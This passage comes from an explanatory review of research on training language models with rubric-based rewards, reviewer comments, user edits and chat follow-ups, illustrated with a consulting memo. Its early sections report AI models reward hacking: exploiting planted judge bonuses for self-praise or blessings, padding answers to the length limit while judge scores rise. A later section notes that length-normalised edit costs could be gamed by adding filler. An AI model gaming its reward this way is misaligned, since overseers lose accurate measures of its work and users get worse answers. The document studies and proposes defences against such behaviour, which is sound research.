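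Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical run with the weak judge, both peaked at step 250. Across three model sizes, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% on the panel's score, while training to the end lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The benefit is modest, but the gap can be measured without an outside judge.

But this signal measures how well a model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's.

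In the same experiment, the untrained model earned 75% of the points by the panel's count when it was given the medical rubric, while the model trained with the weak judge never got above about 38% without it. The untrained model could already do most of what the rubric required, but without the rubric it had no information about what was required.

### Whether other experiments agree

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a known flaw in the reward instead of repeating the earlier training runs, and watched whether a model would find it.

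In one set of experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. Each of the four features was tested on an instruction-following task and a medical one. In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

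The model began exploiting some flaws much sooner than others. It started exploiting the bonus for blessings in medical training around step 68, but the bonus for self-praise in instruction-following training only around step 478. Exploitation tended to start earlier when good answers already contained the rewarded feature, probably because training was reinforcing that feature anyway. Medical training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 when there was no planted flaw, but the score fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

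This shows that a model can discover a judge's weakness through trial and error alone. It is weaker evidence of how serious natural weaknesses are, because the planted bonus was large. Wang and colleagues counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success, so the bonus was worth about as much as a passing answer. They also built an AI agent to look for the start of hacking in the training logs, without seeing the two parts of the reward separately. It detected all six cases, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps.

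Two other teams saw the same divergence without planting anything. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. In both cases, the reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on medical rubrics and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check its answers to the hardest HealthBench questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak, and by the end every answer ran to the length limit.

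The evidence for judge error is fairly strong, although the second of these experiments isn't fully independent, since it also comes from Scale AI and shares an author with the original. There is less evidence on whether gaps in a rubric also make answers worse, because the stronger judges in these last two experiments graded with rubrics too. Wang and colleagues did use tests outside the training rubrics. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the models trained with a planted flaw scored 23.7 to 27.3, below the untrained model's 31.7. The model trained without a planted flaw scored 33.3, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the decline, not gaps in the rubric.

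### Adding criteria during training

One remedy is to add criteria to the rubric as the model develops new habits. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called OnlineRubrics. At each step, the model in training and an earlier version of it each answer the same question eight times. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. It then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to the original rubric.

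If the model starts to open every memo by calling its own analysis comprehensive, and the earlier version didn't, comparing the two can produce a criterion against self-praise. One criterion that emerged in the experiment was to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which is close to the padding that Mahmoud's team later found. But the comparison can't detect a mistake that both versions make.

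Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 everyday requests with human-written rubrics. They tested it on AlpacaEval, where a judge without a rubric compares the model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate after correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human rubrics plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
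| OnlineRubrics, comparing with the previous step's model | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| OnlineRubrics, comparing with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |

These results are also relevant to rubric error, because the large apparent gain from the fixed rubrics disappeared entirely once the test corrected for length. Unlike the medical model, this model did not become worse than its untrained version. Human rubrics, everyday requests or a different judge could explain the difference.

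OnlineRubrics improved on the fixed rubrics by 2 to 4 points after the correction, compared with 8 or 9 points in the raw win rates. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric did about as well as one of the two versions of OnlineRubrics. Comparing answers with each other seems to matter, because criteria that o3-mini drew from one answer at a time produced a raw win rate of only 48.1%.

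### Requiring evidence and rewording criteria

Fan and Yoon start with a failure they call vacuous credit, where a judge gives credit for content that isn't in the answer. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general remarks. For the memo, this would mean deleting the tariff rates but keeping a remark that tariffs deserve attention. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

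The proposed remedy, MetaRubric, replaces the single yes-or-no verdict with three scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the answer satisfies the criterion, one whether it contains the required content, and one whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the answer's score on that criterion. If the memo without tariff rates got 0.9 for satisfaction, 0.1 for content and 0.8 for support, its score would be 0.1. MetaRubric also addresses some rubric error by lowering the reward for irrelevant, incoherent or padded answers.

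Between stages of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often. It also rewords ambiguous criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts new wording only if the judge then agrees more often with a reference panel on a separate set of answers and a reviewing model confirms that the requirement still means the same thing.

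On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, the method beat ordinary training with a fixed rubric by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Scores based on known answers are better evidence than another judge's opinion. But changing the training algorithm while keeping the rubric fixed closed much of the gap. The model with the 20.4-point gain scored 72.0% with the method, 51.6% with ordinary GRPO, and 70.8% with a variant called Dr. GRPO.

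It is also unclear how much the rewording improved the rubric itself. When Fan and Yoon retrained a 4-billion-parameter model with only the final rubric, it scored 9.04 on the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 10.56 for ordinary training with the original rubric and 13.02 for the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they match the mistakes the model is making at the time. If so, a company could not use this method to build one good rubric and reuse it for every new model.

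### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout makes the reward harder to exploit without improving any of the criteria. At each training step, the software ignores a random 30 to 50% of the rubric and scores all 16 answers to a question on the rest. The answers must all be scored on the same criteria. Otherwise, some would score higher because their criteria were easier.

Suppose two memos each beat a rival by 6 points, the first by meeting one extra criterion worth 6 and the second by meeting six extra criteria worth 1 each. If the software drops each criterion with probability one half, both leads average 3 points. But the first memo's lead is either 0 or 6, while the second's is between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. The reward for broad improvement is therefore steadier than the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven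 explanation.

With half the criteria dropped during training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4% in science and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 50.4% and 28.2% without dropout. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Ordinary training had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping at that peak would have helped more than dropout did.

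The medical gain may also be partly due to chance. The team ran one dropout setting twice with a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for training without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is therefore more convincing than the 2-point gain in medicine.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all check the memo's tariff rates and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It added 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine for the largest model, again from single runs.

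### Attacking the rubric before training

The remaining approach tries to find gaps in the rubric before the model in training does. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and another model repairs the rubric. The system keeps the repair only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

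For the memo, the attacker might include the recommendation, the market size and the tariff rates but leave the tariffs out of the profit estimate. The repaired rubric would then require the profit estimate to account for tariffs.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Repair added little length, raising the average from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing out a bad answer.

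The team then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 chat requests, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The evidence that the repaired rubrics reduced reward hacking is indirect. For one model, a competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%) but a lower one after correction for length (31.9% against 33.6%). This suggests that the repaired rubrics encouraged less padding, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the judge wrongly gave credit during training.

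Like the two consulting partners, the attacker and the judge that checks its work have only the request and any context that comes with it, so they would also miss the board's objection to joint ventures.

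## Comments and edits on drafts turned into written criteria

A comment on a draft of the water-filter memo may say that the client's board will never agree to a joint venture. Neither partner's rubric would have contained that objection. Offices produce comments and edits like this every day, and nobody has to pay an expert to write them. But each one concerns a single passage, and training a model requires criteria that also apply to other documents.

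### From margin comments to a rubric

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the Tokyo company Sakana AI for deriving such criteria. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads documents along with their reviewers' comments and writes a first rubric. For each passage that a reviewer commented on, the model then uses the rubric to predict the comment and names the criteria it relied on. A judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern as the real comment, at the same level of detail.

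The model then revises the rubric. Because every prediction comes with its criteria, the model can trace an error to the criterion responsible. It can narrow a criterion that led to the wrong concern, split one that is too broad, or add one for a concern the rubric doesn't cover. After ten rounds, the team kept the rubric that scored best on a separate set of documents and tested it on a third set.

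Each criterion has four parts. Suppose the client's finance director leaves two comments on the memo. Beside "the market for household filters is worth $140 million", the director writes "Where does this come from? The bank will ask." Beside "sales are growing by 12% a year", the comment is just "Source?" The model might derive this criterion:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| When it applies | The memo states a figure about the market without a source |
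| What to say | Ask for the source of that particular figure |
| When it doesn't apply | The memo shows how its author calculated the figure, or gives a source that looks unreliable |
| Examples | The two passages, each with the director's comment |

The two comments don't establish the third part of the criterion, since both concern figures with no source. Comparing the model's predicted comments with the director's actual ones can supply it. If the model predicts a request for a source where the director questioned a calculation, the next revision of the criterion can exclude calculated figures.

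The rubric for a set of research proposals grew from five criteria to a final nine. One criterion is to request a reference when a factual claim lacks one, with "Citation needed!" as an example. Another is to object to marketing words such as "groundbreaking". The revisions added criteria on unclear wording and on literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. They also added one for praise, partly because the reviewer had once complimented an author's footnotes.

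### How well the criteria predict comments

Yoshida and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks.

| What the model had to work from | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The document alone | 2.90 |
| Three similar comments from other documents | 3.97 |
| The first rubric | 4.66 |
| A revised rubric, without links between misses and criteria | 4.78 |
| A revised rubric, with those links | 4.93 |

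The first rubric accounts for about 87% of the total gain. Ten rounds of revision added only 0.27 points, so a company that wanted most of the benefit could skip revision and ask a good model to summarize its reviewers' comments.

The average also combines tasks with very different gains. Only two of the nine use naturally occurring comments: one reviewer's remarks on 12 research proposals, and comments on 500 essays by language learners. A model wrote the comments for the other seven, using HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations in a medical task and one rubric per field in six tasks ranging from chemistry to education. The full method raised the average score from 1.4 to 4.2 on those six tasks, but only from 5.5 to 6.1 on the two with natural comments.

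A likely reason is that a rubric can be recovered from comments that were generated from one, while a real reviewer's comments may not follow any rubric. The essays also left little room for improvement, since the model scored 8.0 without any rubric. On the proposals, the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42, but the test set had only three documents, and scores without a rubric varied by more than 0.42 between runs.

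In one of the misses, the reviewer made a point that a reusable criterion can't supply. The proposal said that its method needed a lot of computing power, which might limit its use in hospitals. The reviewer pointed out that only training needed that power, so the weakness might be an advantage. The predicted comment was instead that acknowledging the constraint was relevant.

On the six tasks with a known rubric, Yoshida and colleagues also checked whether the method recovered it. A judge scored how much of the original rubric the learned one covered, and revision raised this score from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10. The score for avoiding unnecessary criteria fell from 7.99 to 7.80. More than half of the improvement in coverage came from the health task, where the coverage score rose from 3.0 to 6.8.

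The learned rubrics also helped a model improve documents. The team had a model write deliberately poor drafts and then revise them three times. Without a rubric, the revisions satisfied an average of 3.41 more items on the original rubric than the drafts did. The gain was 4.03 items with the first learned rubric and 4.30 with the final one. In education, however, the learned rubrics made no difference.

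All of these experiments put the rubric in a model's prompt. Using it as a reward in training would be a harder test. The instructions for writing the rubric describe it as "not a normative checklist" but a summary of what reviewers chose to comment on. A model rewarded for whatever the proposal reviewer praised might fill its work with footnotes. The experiments also specified which passages the model should comment on, so they didn't test whether it would leave a good passage alone.

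The joint-venture comment would be difficult for this method too. The model is instructed to remove case-specific details as far as reuse requires. Removing the client's name would turn the board's decision into a rule against joint ventures for every client, unless the criterion were otherwise limited to that client.

### From edits to a description of preferences

Many people fix a draft without explaining what was wrong with it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model write the explanation. They called the general set-up PRELUDE and their method CIPHER.

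Suppose a client turns a memo's opening paragraphs into bullet points. If the edit exceeds a set size, GPT-4 compares the two versions and writes a description such as "prefers bullet points". The software stores the description with a numerical representation of the task. When the client makes another request, the software finds up to five similar past tasks, GPT-4 merges their descriptions into one, and the software adds it to the prompt. The model's weights never change. The client can read and correct the description.

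Gao and colleagues measured editing as the fewest tokens a user would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. Their user was also GPT-4, with hidden preferences that depended on document type, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. Over 200 tasks, CIPHER cut total editing from 48,269 tokens to 32,974 for summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. Drafts from a model given the true preferences needed 6,573 tokens of editing for summaries and 1,851 for emails.

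Two simpler methods inferred one preference for all documents. They did worse on summaries than no learning did, with totals of 57,915 and 65,218. A company that pooled edits from a bank and a charity could have the same problem.

The method assumes that a hidden preference drives all of a user's edits. The simulated user fits this assumption because its instructions contain the preference. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether the results would hold for people by running a simplified version with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 human participants. In the simulation, two learning methods beat the baseline after one edit. With people, showing the model earlier edits brought no significant improvement across ten summaries.

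The other method, which wrote preferences down much as CIPHER does, did reduce editing. But only eight people had used it, and all of them seemed to cut sentences and reword little. Gröner and Chiou attributed the reduction to fatigue and slow loading times, and concluded that neither method was worth its cost. They had left out CIPHER's search for similar tasks, so the study did not test CIPHER directly, but it does suggest that simulated users make preferences too easy to infer. Summaries edited for children averaged 157 tokens when GPT-4o edited them and 88 when people did, and GPT-4o's style was more consistent.

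The descriptions themselves could also be unhelpful. In one case the model correctly wrote that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it did not record the length before or after the edit. Its later summaries were no shorter.

### Three ways to train on the same edit

Developers can also use edits to update the model's weights. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. Here, x is the request, y is the draft and y′ is the edited version.

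Training can ignore the draft and treat the edited version, y′, as text to imitate. It then maximizes the average of log π(y′ | x), where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y′ given the prompt x.

*A preferred version.* Training widens the gap between the two versions by maximizing log σ(m), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and

m = β · [log(π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)) − log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

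Here π₀ is the model before training and β sets the scale. At the start, m is 0 and σ(m) is 0.5. If training doubles the edited memo's probability and halves the draft's, then with β = 1, m is log 4 and σ(m) is 0.8.

Each draft's score is the amount of editing it received. A second model learns to predict this score, and reinforcement learning then trains the writing model to produce drafts that the second model predicts will need little editing.

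Misra and colleagues prove what each approach needs in order to work. For the first two, they assume that users tend to edit toward better text. If an ideal writer would produce a memo with sources three times as often as the same memo without them, users must be three times as likely to add the sources as to remove them. They also assume that every user has at least some chance, γ, of reaching the best possible version in one edit. It follows that an edit shrinks the gap between the model's output and the ideal:

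gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) · gap before editing

If γ is 0.2, as much as 80% of the gap may remain. A model that imitates edited texts can end up with this same gap, however many edits a company collects. Learning from preferences avoids this limit because it requires only a judgment of which version is better, but it needs pairs that cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. The cost approach requires that the original model produce good drafts often enough and that a model can learn to predict the cost from limited data.

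In all three results, the best model is the one whose drafts need the least editing, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This measure is a proxy for good work, and the theory assumes it is a suitable one.

To test the theory, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. A simulated "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every hidden preference, while a "weak" one edited it to satisfy only some. The strong user then edited the trained models' drafts. The table gives the average amount of editing as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

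| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

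Imitation worked much better on summaries when the edits were thorough, as the theory predicts. Preference training handled partial edits better, but in one case it left the model worse than before training. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the team had to cut the repetition from the output. Combining the two methods was by far the best approach for summaries but brought almost no benefit for emails with partial edits.

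The last row is a compromise in which the software tries the trained models in turn and increasingly uses whichever needs the least editing. It is also the safest choice, since its worst result was 0.44, compared with 0.49 for doing both at once, 0.93 for imitation and 1.08 for preference training. Misra and colleagues did not run the cost approach, which they found difficult to implement.

Dividing the amount of editing by the draft's length also makes reward hacking possible. If a client changes 200 words of a 1,000-word memo, the penalty is 0.2. If the model adds 1,000 harmless words that the client doesn't bother to delete, the penalty for the same changes is only 0.1.

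### Typos, new facts and tired readers

The theory assumes that edits tend to improve the text, given the information the model had. That assumption is often false in ordinary office work. The table shows how the three approaches apply to edits of the memo.

| What the client does | Imitation | Preference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a typo but leaves a false market figure | Makes the false figure more likely | Hardly affects the figure | Scores the draft as nearly perfect |
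| Changes a tariff from 5% to 8% because the government raised it after the draft | Teaches the model to write 8% when its sources give 5% | Teaches the model to prefer 8% to 5% despite its sources | Penalizes a draft that was right when the model wrote it |
| Accepts a weak memo without reading it closely | Makes the weak memo more likely | Has no effect, because the two versions are identical | Scores the memo as perfect |

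Preference training handles the typo case best because the false figure appears in both versions, so its effects nearly cancel. But it doesn't teach the model that the figure is wrong either. The cost approach does especially poorly here. In a 5,000-word memo, correcting one wrong number has an edit cost of 0.0002, the same as fixing a typo, while changing the format could have an edit cost a thousand times as high. CIPHER would also miss the problem, because an edit that small falls below a typical threshold and the software would store the preferences behind the draft as if they had worked.

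The evidence on edits that add new facts is much better. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted the clinical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor may add a finding from an examination they didn't describe aloud, or something they learned from a colleague afterwards. Such edits can be correct even though the model had no way to produce them.

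The real notes are private, so the team built a partly artificial set from 5,821 hospital stays. Three small models drafted summaries of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the doctor had written at the time. The team then trained each model to imitate the edited versions of its own drafts. The new summaries shared more medical terms with the doctors' versions but contained more unsupported claims. Qwen2.5-7B learned to add the kind of detail doctors write without having the facts to support it. Its overlap in terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its rating for accuracy against the patient's records fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

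The remedy was to undo unsupported edits before training. GPT-5.5 divided each revision into separate changes, one per apparent intention, and checked whether the patient's records supported them. Software then reversed the unsupported changes and kept the rest. Models trained on the filtered summaries kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and, in eight cases, judged the untrained model's summaries better supported than those from the model trained without filtering. After filtering, the trained model did as well or better in nine.

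The filter makes mistakes. It agreed with clinicians on about 78% of the changes when deciding whether the records supported them, but on only 13 of 25 when separating personal taste from general improvements. Some of the changes judged unsupported may also have had support in notes that were missing from the data.

A filter like this would discard the client's most useful edit. If the client deletes the joint-venture section because of a decision by its board, nothing in the model's sources supports the deletion, so the software would restore the section. The model shouldn't learn to guess at board decisions, but somebody should record this decision for the next memo.

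*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts plans and invitations for people who organize university seminars. It learns from their edits more cautiously than CIPHER. A model records what the user changed and at what stage, with the instruction "Do not infer motives". The system learns only format and style from edits to emails, and ignores changes to content such as dates. When a speaker asks for something unexpected, such as presenting over Zoom, the system asks the organizer what to do and saves the answer as a written policy, which the organizer can later change or delete.

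In a two-day study with ten people, the average rating for how well the system's policies and templates matched users' values rose from 5.50 to 6.12 out of 7, and reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88. The study had no comparison group, and participants were also getting used to the system, so it's unclear from these figures how much the recorded edits helped. Two organizers then used the system for three real events and had to keep adjusting its policies and tone. Still, it's sensible to ask a question when the reason for an edit is unclear. The client could answer "Is this about joint ventures in general, or only this client?" in a few seconds.

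A tired reader may accept a weak draft without editing it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes studies in which writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. Edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that, in the first study, the researchers stopped measuring how much writers edited and recorded only whether they had changed anything. Some writers may have agreed with every word, but the lack of edits doesn't show how many did.

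In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, participants rated each summary before editing it. They edited higher-rated summaries less, but the correlation was only −0.32. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged, assuming that they weren't taking the task seriously, and another 18 who had finished in under five minutes. A company training on its customers' edits would have many such people in its data and no ratings to compare the edits with.

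A system that learns criteria from edits could discard every unedited draft, as preference training in effect does, but it would also lose the drafts that people left alone because they were good. Later behavior can help distinguish these from drafts that went unedited for other reasons, for instance if the client complains in chat the next day or a programmer soon deletes the code they accepted.

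## Follow-up messages in chat logs

People who get a memo from a chatbot often write back, and their next message can show what was wrong with it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort these replies into praise and four kinds of negative feedback. The client for the water-filter memo might write any of the following:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, just what I needed." |
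| Rephrasing the request | "I'm asking whether we'd make money in Vietnam." |
| Pointing out an error | "That market figure can't be right." |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "That's the market for bottled water. Use household filters." |
| Asking for something missing | "What are the tariffs?" |

The client could also add a requirement, such as the board's objection to joint ventures, or move on to an unrelated task.

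Developers can turn each follow-up message from a user into a label or a written criterion, or use its words to recalculate how probable each part of the model's answer should have been. Much of the research uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations between OpenAI's GPT models and users who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 WildChat follow-ups. The model labeled 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral, meaning they expressed no opinion. In a hand-checked sample, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests. Liu and colleagues labeled 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found much more feedback, which appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their sample is small, and they define feedback more broadly, counting rephrased requests and questions about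 missing information.

### Turning replies into labels

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) presents SPUR, a method that uses a language model to identify how satisfied and dissatisfied users write. SPUR derives a rubric from conversations already labeled for satisfaction and uses it to score new ones. Unlike a physician's rubric for HealthBench, which describes a good answer, a SPUR rubric describes a user's reaction. It can show that a client was unhappy with a memo, which makes it useful as a product metric, but not what the memo should have contained.

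*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted SPUR's rubrics into nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. It used GPT-4 to search 148,715 WildChat conversations for these signs and found at least one in about 12.8% of them. GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators moderately well on dissatisfaction (κ = 0.50) and better on satisfaction (κ = 0.69).

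GPT-4 then summarized what each user seemed to want. If the client wrote "Too long, just tell me whether to go in", the summary might be "prefers short, direct answers". GPT-4 wrote a new answer with that summary in its prompt, and each preference pair ranked the new answer above the one that had drawn the complaint. This produced 20,281 pairs, but the users never saw the new answers, so nobody knows whether they would have liked them.

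Training on these pairs raised the small model Phi 3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.3% to 34.9%. Most of that gain probably came from GPT-4's writing, because Phi 3 reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues trained it on pairs that GPT-4 had written and ranked without user feedback. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher without the feedback (40.6%) than with it (39.4%), although it did better with the feedback when it wrote its own training answers.

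Peng and colleagues used replies to train a reward model, which predicts how a user would react to an answer and so can score answers that no user has seen. They sorted replies into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, engagement and explicit satisfaction. They discarded the neutral ones and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 labeled answers. The reward model estimates the probability that the reaction y would be above each of the lower three levels:

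R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for a memo, its reward is 2.6.

Using this reward to choose between Llama-3.1-8B's own answers during training raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 33.1% to 41.3%, compared with 37.9% for a conventional reward model trained on pairs of answers. When Peng and colleagues held the amount of data constant, reward models trained on replies from ten times as many users were more accurate.

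A few misleading complaints can badly distort a reward model, however. Users sometimes complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. The corrections raised the rate at which the reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but they lowered its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97.0% to 72.0%. In office work, a client who hasn't supplied any costs might similarly complain that a memo doesn't estimate profits.

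The two schemes also classify ordinary questions differently. If the client asks "What are the tariffs?", Liu and colleagues would count it as negative feedback, because the memo left something out. Peng and colleagues treat a related question as engagement, a mildly positive sign. *BoRP* (2026), a method for evaluating chatbots, also scores a related follow-up 4 out of 5 for user acceptance. Either reading could be right, and a client from a culture that avoids direct criticism might ask the question as a complaint.

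*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, a 2026 study of software agents, labels corrections separately from changes of direction. This distinction is useful because a client who receives a memo on Vietnam and now wants to consider Thailand has not found a fault in the memo.

### Learning from the words themselves

Labels discard most of the information in a user's reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labels by using the model's own ability to understand a complaint. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only."

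The software adds this complaint to the original prompt, describes it as a future message from the user, and tells the model to take it into account. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the software calculates how probable each token of the old answer is now and compares that with its earlier probability:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here x is the conversation up to the request, o is the user's reply, yᵢ is the answer's i-th token, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it. Suppose "YES" had a probability of 0.80 without the complaint and 0.84 with it. Its advantage is about +0.05, so training hardly changes its probability. If the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the comma's advantage is about −2.3, and training makes the model much less likely to continue past "YES".

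The calculation resembles the self-internalization gap but uses the user's reply instead of the rubric. It also addresses a weakness of rubric rewards, which give every word of an answer the same advantage. For example, a complaint about the memo's market figure could lower the probability of that figure without affecting the recommendation.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. These contained about 50,000 interactions, each made up of a request, an answer and the user's reply. The table shows the results for the two Qwen3 models.

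| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Hard prompts in math and coding (Arena-Hard) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

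The 8-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark, while the smaller one gained more on AlpacaEval but got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that a model must be good at understanding complaints before it can learn from them. Older GPT models had written the logged answers, and training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying them.

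The method also worked, though less well, on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Random conversations do little harm partly because unrelated replies barely change the token probabilities. For example, when a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27\*4?", every token in the email had an advantage close to zero.

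A reply doesn't always explain the problem well enough. If the client just writes "This won't work for us", the model may not be able to tell which sentences to change. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) used a similar calculation to train agents, but also gave the model the final outcome and a written diagnosis of what had gone wrong. Agents trained with only the next observation scored 4.5 points lower.

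### When this would serve the user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give conditions under which their training would maximize r, the value of an answer to the user. They describe these conditions as idealized. Users must choose replies by a rule much like the one in Jeon and colleagues' formula, so that a more valuable reply is exponentially more likely:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

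The model, when it has the reply in its prompt, must also change the probabilities of its answers exactly as Bayes' rule would:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

Under these assumptions, the average advantage of a whole answer is r(x, y) − log Z(x, y). Z is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the replies users would typically send after that request.

Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret this as maximizing the user's reward, apart from a normalization term, log Z. But log Z depends on the answer, so it can matter a great deal. Suppose one memo gives the client a reward of 1 whatever the client writes next, and another gives −1. Then log Z is 1 for the first memo and −1 for the second, and both have an average advantage of zero. The result supports the method only if log Z is about the same across answers, so the benchmark scores are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

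### Complaints that contain new information

The user in the YES or NO example complained about an instruction the model had already received, but many replies contain new information. If a client replies that the board has ruled out joint ventures, the words recommending one become less probable. As with criteria learned from comments, the model could then apply one client's rule to every client, especially since clients who like joint ventures have less reason to reply.

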